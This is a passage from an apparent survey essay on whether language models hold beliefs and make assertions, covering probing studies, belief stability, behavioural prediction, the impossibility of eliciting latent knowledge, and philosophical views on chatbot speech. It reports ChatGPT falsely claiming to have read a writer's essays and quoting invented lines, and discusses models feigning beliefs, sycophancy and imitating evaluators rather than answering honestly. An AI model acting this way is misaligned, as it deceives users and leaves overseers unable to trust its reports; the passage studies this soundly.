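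In a simpler experiment, Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements were true and altered the internal activity along the direction thought to represent truth. They found that this could make the models treat false statements as true. This is evidence that the models use that direction, but only in a task that asks about truth directly. Testing for use more widely is hard because nobody fully understands how a model produces its text. Accurate beliefs help both truthful and deceitful systems, which will use them differently.

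*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) comes closer to testing the ordinary role of belief. It examines whether models retract their wrong answers, which they seldom do even when they have the knowledge to correct themselves. Models tended to represent the answers they kept as correct and those they retracted as incorrect, even where this did not match the facts. Changing this representation changed whether they retracted an answer, so the representation seems to reflect what the model takes to be true, including its mistakes.

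Ying and colleagues found that pushing a model's activity along a narrow direction of truth made it more confident in correct answers, while pushing it along the general direction made it slightly worse. The general direction therefore did poorly on use, even though it did best on uniformity.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested all four standards together. Large models did well on accuracy, and altering their activity along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. Training on varied data gave directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads, the small components that move information between words. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some philosophical accounts, such as those that define a belief by its function. This is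 the most direct answer so far to the question Herrmann and Levinstein left open. Ying and colleagues' result is a reason to check that a single representation meets all four standards.

### Do the beliefs last?

We also expect beliefs to persist unless something changes them. Herrmann and Levinstein did not make persistence a fifth standard, because philosophers disagree about it and the techniques for testing it were still new.

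In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly choose one of ten numbers or objects and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked the model, in the copy, what it had chosen. In nearly every game the answer changed at least once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its number at every turn, but its object at only 12% of turns.

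These answers may not reveal a belief. Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the question changes the model's internal state, so the answer shows only what the model favours once asked. The model may not have settled on an answer before the question, just as it may never have chosen an object in the game of twenty questions that Shanahan and colleagues describe.

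Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measured the stability of models' factual beliefs in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. A model might be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but not have ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo would then be more fragile. For each belief P, they took every other statement x that the model did not reject and used a probe to estimate the probability of P given x. The stability of P is the share of those statements for which this probability stays above the threshold for belief. Across 12 models, average stability was typically 0.88 for beliefs about the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines.

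They then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs changed more on average than stable ones that the probe had rated equally probable. So a measurement inside the network gave some indication of how the model would behave under pressure. The same statements tended to be fragile across different models, which could partly reflect the statements or the method rather than how each model's beliefs fit together.

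### Belief as what predicts behaviour

If Ann takes an umbrella, moves the picnic indoors and turns down a bet on sunshine, we can infer that she believes it will rain, because that one belief explains all three actions. Interpretationism applies this kind of reasoning to any system. As Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman put the view in 2025, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. On this view, a system's internal workings matter only through their effects on what it does.

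Many philosophers think real belief requires more than this, perhaps consciousness or the right kind of internal state. They can still use the same evidence if they speak, as Chalmers does, of "quasi-beliefs", which need not be real beliefs.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how well such predictions work. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, they used 16 prompts, three to ask how likely something was and 13 to ask for a decision.

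Many of the decisions were the same choice in different words. The model might be told to act if the probability was above one third, told that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that would win two points or lose one. In all three cases, a model that maximised its expected score would act whenever the probability was above one third. Smolin and Wilder brought back the bets that Herrmann and Levinstein had set aside, but they did not treat any single bet as revealing the model's belief.

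Instead, they inferred one number for each case, a degree of belief z between 0 and 1, from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others. A sufficiently flexible formula could extract almost any behaviour from one number, so they used a simple one in which a higher z always makes acting more likely. For decisions with a threshold τ, it is

logit Pr(act) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

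Here logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), α measures the model's general leaning towards or against acting, and β measures how sharply its behaviour changes around the threshold.

Suppose z = 0.6, τ = 1/3, α = 0 and β = 2. The odds for z are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which is 3 times the threshold's odds of 0.5. Because β is 2, we square this ratio to get odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of acting. If z were exactly 1/3, the chance would be 50%.

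For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Those models also responded differently to equivalent prompts, often needing more confidence to accept a bet. These differences had largely disappeared in the strongest model. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

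For the best models, the answer to one direct question about the probability had over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This supports MASK's use of neutral questions, at least where the model has no reason to mislead. Ren and colleagues also found that larger models passed their consistency checks more often.

Beliefs in this sense can change while a model reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This fits the idea that the believer is a model in a particular conversation, although answers from other runs of the same model still had some predictive value. Such changes also matter for probes. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that simple probes reading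 one point in a model's reasoning predicted its final answer little better than chance, while probes that drew on the whole passage succeeded.

### Where the two methods disagree

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes models whose internal activity held more accurate information about hidden parts of a game, such as an opponent's card, than their stated beliefs did. Someone who identifies beliefs from internal activity would say that such a model believes the more accurate estimate. An interpretationist would want to know which estimate its moves followed. The model's statements about itself are not enough to settle this. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) could predict models' choices from an inferred reason, but the reasons the models gave only partly matched it.

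The methods can also give different results for a model that behaves consistently but stores truth differently for each topic. It would pass Smolin and Wilder's test but fail the uniformity requirement. The interpretationist seems to have the better case here, since Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity mainly because it makes beliefs easier for us to read.

A consistent pretence is harder for the interpretationist to detect. Suppose a model represents a patient as probably ill but answers all 16 prompts as if the patient were healthy. Smolin and Wilder's method would infer a low z and predict the answers very well, but it would have measured the belief the model was acting out. A probe might expose the difference, but the results on sycophancy give reason to doubt that it would still work when the model was deceiving someone. The behavioural study also covers only single decisions about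 yes-or-no unknowns. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

### Can training make a model report its beliefs?

If we can't be sure of reading a model's beliefs, we might try to train it to report them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on this approach in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, a model learns from a human engineer's verdicts to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every verdict in training is right, the model could learn either to report what it believes about the code or to predict what the engineer would say. Both would score perfectly in training and give different answers only later, on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

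The theorem shows that training may produce the system that imitates the evaluator if the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside training and training does not favour one fully capable system over another. Perfect feedback during training does not remove the risk. A related theorem shows that every fully capable system will be an imitator if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict.

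The first result is only about what may happen, so training of this kind could still produce an honest system. The proofs also make strong assumptions. They assume that the system has beliefs, in the form of a model of the world that uses the same variables as the world itself, and they count an answer as honest if it gives the system's best guess. "Fully capable" means that the system acts optimally under every change in its circumstances. Friedl and colleagues also prove that for a capable enough system with enough information, honest answers and true answers are the same. That supports the expectation in *Truthful AI* that a fully truthful system would almost certainly be honest, but only under these conditions.

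The impossibility result covers training that depends only on the system's behavior. Friedl and colleagues suggest also using evidence from inside the network. But an ordinary probe is also trained on labels, and people can reliably label only sentences they can judge. The probe could learn to detect what a human evaluator would accept, and we would not notice until the model had information that we lacked.

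## Whether a chatbot's statements are assertions

Even a perfect method of reading a model's beliefs would not show that the model is honest, because an honest speaker must also assert things. A liar asserts what she does not believe, while an actor who says "It's raining" on stage asserts nothing, even if she knows it is raining.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) retells a conversation between ChatGPT and the writer Amanda Guinzburg. In 2025 Guinzburg gave ChatGPT links to her essays and asked it to help her choose which to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT praised the essays. When she asked whether it was reading them, it answered that it was, "every word", and quoted lines she had not written. After she pointed this out, it admitted that it had failed to open one essay but falsely implied that it had read others. Guinzburg was certainly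 misled, but philosophers disagree about whether ChatGPT asserted anything to her.

### The case for chatbot assertion

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives several reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. One is that their outputs often have the function of informing people, and many theories hold that assertion aims at truth or has the function of giving hearers true beliefs. A base model's outputs may function only as likely text, but developers fine-tune assistants to give correct answers, and people keep using them because the answers are informative often enough.

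Chatbots also seem to do different things with their sentences, such as asking, warning, quoting and telling stories. If you asked about Oxford's geology and a chatbot wrote that a dragon lives under the city, you would complain that it made this up, but you wouldn't complain if you had asked for a story. The complaint makes sense only if the chatbot presents some sentences as fact and others as fiction.

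We also expect people who assert something to defend it, give their reasons, avoid contradicting it and withdraw it if it turns out to be wrong. Williams and Bayne think advanced chatbots do all this impressively, though far from perfectly. Guinzburg's conversation contains both a defence and a retraction, but neither had much to do with what ChatGPT had done. Models also seldom retract wrong answers, and they may apologise too easily. In an example from *Beyond Bullshit*, a user opened a conversation by telling Microsoft Copilot that an answer it gave some days earlier had cost them $130. Copilot apologised, presumably without being able to see the answer. So chatbots behave like asserters after making a statement, but this is weaker evidence that they assert things than it first appears.

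### Four objections

Someone who recites a sentence in a language they don't know asserts nothing, so assertion seems to require understanding. Critics argue that a model trained only on text can at best master linguistic form, since it has never seen red or felt sad. Williams and Bayne reply that understanding comes in degrees. Blind people partly understand "red", and understanding "infinity" or "gene" depends mainly on knowing how the idea is used in reasoning. Most leading systems now also process images and sound.

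A person can understand "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" and say it only to test a microphone, without asserting it. Assertion seems to require both an intention to tell someone something and the capacity for belief. (Requiring actual belief in what is said would make lying impossible.) Williams and Bayne answer that models have belief-like states to some degree. For intentions, they cite a 2023 study by Todd and colleagues, which found internal states that represent tasks such as translating into Spanish or naming a country's capital. Altering these states can start or stop the task across a wide range of texts. This is some evidence that models have states that guide action, but a state that makes a model name capitals still falls short of an intention to tell someone what the capital of Chad is.

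The third objection is that models may not be able to think about other minds well enough to assert anything. On Paul Grice's influential account, when Bob tells Alice that Burundi is south of Rwanda, he intends her to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to believe it partly because she recognises it. This requires some ability to think about Alice's thoughts. Williams and Bayne accept that models did this unreliably in tests from 2023 and 2024. Those tests are weak evidence about the best models now. Williams and Bayne add that children under three arguably can't do it either, and that adults often use cruder shortcuts.

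Finally, assertion has rules, though philosophers disagree about whether you may assert only what you know, what you believe, what you have good grounds for, or what is true. On many views, such rules are part of what makes something an assertion, just as moving pieces around a board is chess only if the rules of chess are in force. If the rules bind only speakers who understand them, Williams and Bayne can again reply that chatbots mostly follow them and so probably encode them at least implicitly. An objection based on a different account of what puts the rules in force is harder to answer.

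### Can anyone sanction a chatbot?

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, give two requirements for being able to assert. The speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that their purpose is to convey how things are, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. Base models don't meet the first requirement. Models fine-tuned to be correct, or to stick to their supporting evidence, may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that they still can't be sanctioned.

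If Bob keeps telling people things that turn out to be false, they stop believing him, and he is worse off. As Williams and Bayne set out the account, sanctions of this kind depend on three conditions:

- The speaker's audience keeps track of its credibility.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

People keep track of which chatbots are reliable. Some chatbots may be sensitive to this, because human judgments of their credibility shape their behaviour during training. To show that this sensitivity isn't enough for assertion, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After a certain number of presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to a loss of credibility, but it still seems wrong to say that the thermometer asserts that it is 20 degrees, or that pressing the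 button sanctions it, because the thermometer has no interests that a loss of credibility could harm. Butlin and Viebahn think that a system with interests would probably have to be conscious, or to care about something in itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

The requirement is about what kind of agent can be sanctioned, so a dying man with no further use for his reputation can still assert where he hid the money, because he has been that kind of agent all his life. It is less clear what counts as caring about a sanction. Suppose an AI agent works on a task for days and will lose access to the files it needs if its user stops trusting it. It has something to lose if frustrating its goal is bad for it, but it may not if harm requires feeling. Butlin and Viebahn don't offer a theory of interests, so their argument is only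 as strong as the case that chatbots have no interests.

Williams and Bayne instead conclude that if chatbots meet only some of these conditions, they may be partway to asserting. The thermometer doesn't assert even in part, because it can't defend its readings, switch to telling a story or understand what it displays. But if we imagine giving it those abilities one by one, they say, that becomes less obvious.

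Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also thinks that asserting requires caring, but about the listener. Ideally, a person who tells someone something considers the listener's aims and tries to get things right for them. Almotahari calls this discursive respect and argues that we owe it to anyone who shows it to us. Almotahari holds that we don't owe it to language models, and concludes that they don't show it and therefore cannot assert. This will not persuade someone who is unsure what we owe to language models, since the argument takes the answer as a premise.

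### Who answers for a falsehood?

Several philosophers look for a middle position, and their proposals differ over who is answerable for what ChatGPT told Guinzburg.

In 2013 Philip Nickel suggested that a machine might make assertions by proxy for a person or company, who would then be responsible for them, although he allowed that sometimes nobody is responsible. He compared this to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, where the request is his even though she does the talking. In 2022 Mitchell Green and Jan Michel gave the example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and endorses whatever the system issues. Chirag Arora defended another version of the proxy view in 2024.

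The police example is convincing because the department has agreed in advance to stand behind the fines. It is much harder to identify anyone ChatGPT was speaking for when it claimed to have read the essays. As Stone and Stojnić point out, the engineers behind an automatic sign at a railway station decide what information it conveys, but no designer decided what ChatGPT should tell Guinzburg. Butlin and Viebahn raise a further objection, which Williams and Bayne endorse. A proxy that reads out a script is only a conduit, and on Arora's account even talking clocks make proxy assertions. If the proxy chooses its own words, as a spokesperson does, it is itself asserting what its principal thinks, and so needs all the abilities in dispute. Rejecting the proxy view would not clear OpenAI of responsibility, however, because a company can be responsible for a harmful product without having asserted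 anything.

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that talking to a chatbot is a kind of make-believe. Users treat the chatbot as someone who speaks, much as children treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. The users do the pretending, whereas on the role-play account the model plays a character. Mallory thinks we can still learn about the world this way, and compares chatbots to scientific instruments. That suggests treating a falsehood like a faulty reading and holding responsible whoever made the instrument or relied on it. Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop. Fictionalism also fits Guinzburg's conversation poorly, since she doesn't seem to have been pretending when she asked whether ChatGPT was really reading her work.

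Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever would rather change the theory of assertion. In 2021 they argued that existing theories are modelled too closely on human beings, and predicted that a more abstract notion of "saying" would fit AI systems. By 2025 they were defending their "Whole Hog Thesis", that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that believes things and makes assertions. If they are right, ChatGPT itself made a false assertion to Guinzburg and may have lied to her. Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever did not develop the revised theory or show that it would be better than existing ones. Stone and Stojnić similarly object that the later work never explains what ChatGPT's intentions to communicate would consist of.

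Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots make proto-assertions, meaning speech that has only some of the features of assertion, or has them only in part. Their example is a toddler who is asked what she did today and says "Zoo!" It is hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. They think chatbots have a different mix of abilities from toddlers. A chatbot has a much better grasp of the rules of assertion, for instance. Green and Michel deny that speech acts can come in degrees, and it does sound odd to say that someone partly promised. But the abilities that assertion depends on clearly develop gradually, even if each promise is all or nothing. When a toddler calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur, adults correct her, but they don't hold her responsible the way they would an adult. If chatbots are similar, users can correct them, while the companies that build and deploy them are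 responsible for any harm.

### Do the words mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* and deny that ChatGPT's sentences mean anything. They argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they assume she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false, which suggests that her intention fixed the meaning of "bat". They extend the point to all words, because any word could have meant something else. "Boot", for example, can mean part of a car in Britain but means footwear in Canada.

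The intention need not be conscious, as long as Sita's thought about an animal explains her words. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think models lack even this. A program cuts text into pieces and numbers each piece, and "bat" gets the same number and initial vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. The model then learns only which pieces tend to follow which. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that if English words had different meanings but occurred in the same patterns, training would produce the same model. They think we supply the meaning ourselves when we read a chatbot's answer, by pretending a competent speaker wrote it. They call this ersatz meaning, and they accept that we can gain knowledge from it.

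The argument about "bat" works only for the first step of processing. Stone and Stojnić explain that the network then computes a new representation of each word from its context, so "racket" near "tennis" gets a different representation from "racket" meaning a noise. The argument about patterns is harder to dismiss, but people write "umbrella" near "rain" because of what umbrellas do, and it is hard to see why the pattern would persist if the words meant something else.

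Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as three claims that can't all be true: chatbot talk is meaningful, meaningful talk requires intentions to communicate, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that chatbot talk is meaningful, while Cappelen and Dever hold that chatbots do have the intentions. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaningful talk requires these intentions, because they think it doesn't require them in people either.

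In one of Stone and Stojnić's examples, a doctor means to remind his child about a school test but sends "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse, who gives a patient a test. The doctor didn't mean that, but the nurse can fairly say that she followed his message. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the doctor did intend his words to mean something, just to someone else. Slips of the tongue are harder for them to explain. A person who intends to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat", and has then used the word "bat" without intending to. For Stone and Stojnić, which word someone has used depends on which one their speech production process selected and on the history connecting that word to earlier speakers. This would also explain the case of Sita. She selected the word for the animal, so what she said was false, whatever role her intentions played. Stone and Stojnić argue that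 language models select words by a comparable process, and that their words inherit the same history.

Stone and Stojnić call meaning a "low bar", and they leave aside whether Claude itself means anything when it outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain". If they are right, a chatbot's sentence can be true or false even if nobody has asserted it, and a truthfulness standard requires only that. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, evaluators would have to judge the sentence's ersatz meaning instead. Nobody would then have told Guinzburg anything false, but a company would still have built a system whose output she could hardly help reading as if someone were telling her something.

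### Do models understand what assertion requires?

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it, then denies that she does. The absurdity disappears if she is only reading "It is raining" aloud from a page.

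Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether models can tell the difference. They built Moore's sentences from 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open-weight models whether a speaker who sincerely said them made sense. Overall, the models ranked the sentences as people do, accepting Moore's sentences less often than ordinary ones ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay") and more often than contradictions ("The side gate is closed, but it isn't").

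The researchers then changed the situation. A teacher asks Robin to read out the sentence on her worksheet and add a comment. She reads "The side gate is closed" and adds that she doesn't believe it. The change in how often models accepted each kind of sentence, in percentage points, was:

| What Robin says in class | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, first half read aloud | +53 | +40 |
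| Ordinary sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" (not read aloud) | −4 | +10 |

So the models were responding mostly to the fact that Robin was reading, not to the classroom. But they don't seem to have reached their answers by reasoning about her. In another test, Robin has evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but does not believe it. Asked what she might say, most models ruled out "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is". Asked who might say that sentence, many of the same models accepted someone in her position. Reasoning made such mismatches more common. In their written reasoning, the models often applied a rule they had already learned, and the Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.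 They caution that written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, and that larger commercial models may behave differently. The mismatch did, however, appear across the model families and sizes they tested.

The study tests whether models understand what assertion requires, not whether they assert. Someone can know the rules of chess without playing, and children make assertions long before they can explain the rules for making them. The results do support Williams and Bayne's more modest claim that chatbots partly understand the norms of assertion.

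### Sincere and performative statements

Developers have to decide which statements their honesty rules cover, whatever philosophers conclude. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, applies its honesty norms to sincere assertions. Brainstorming, arguing a side, persuasive writing and playing a role the user has set up do not count as lying, because both sides understand that these performative statements don't express the speaker's own view.

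By this test, Gemini's assurance to the President in the MASK scene looks performative, because the prompt gave it the role of a Secret Service agent. ChatGPT's claim to have read every word of the essays would count as sincere, because Guinzburg asked a direct question without setting up a fiction. A developer can make this distinction by looking at how the user framed the conversation, without deciding whether chatbots assert in the full sense.
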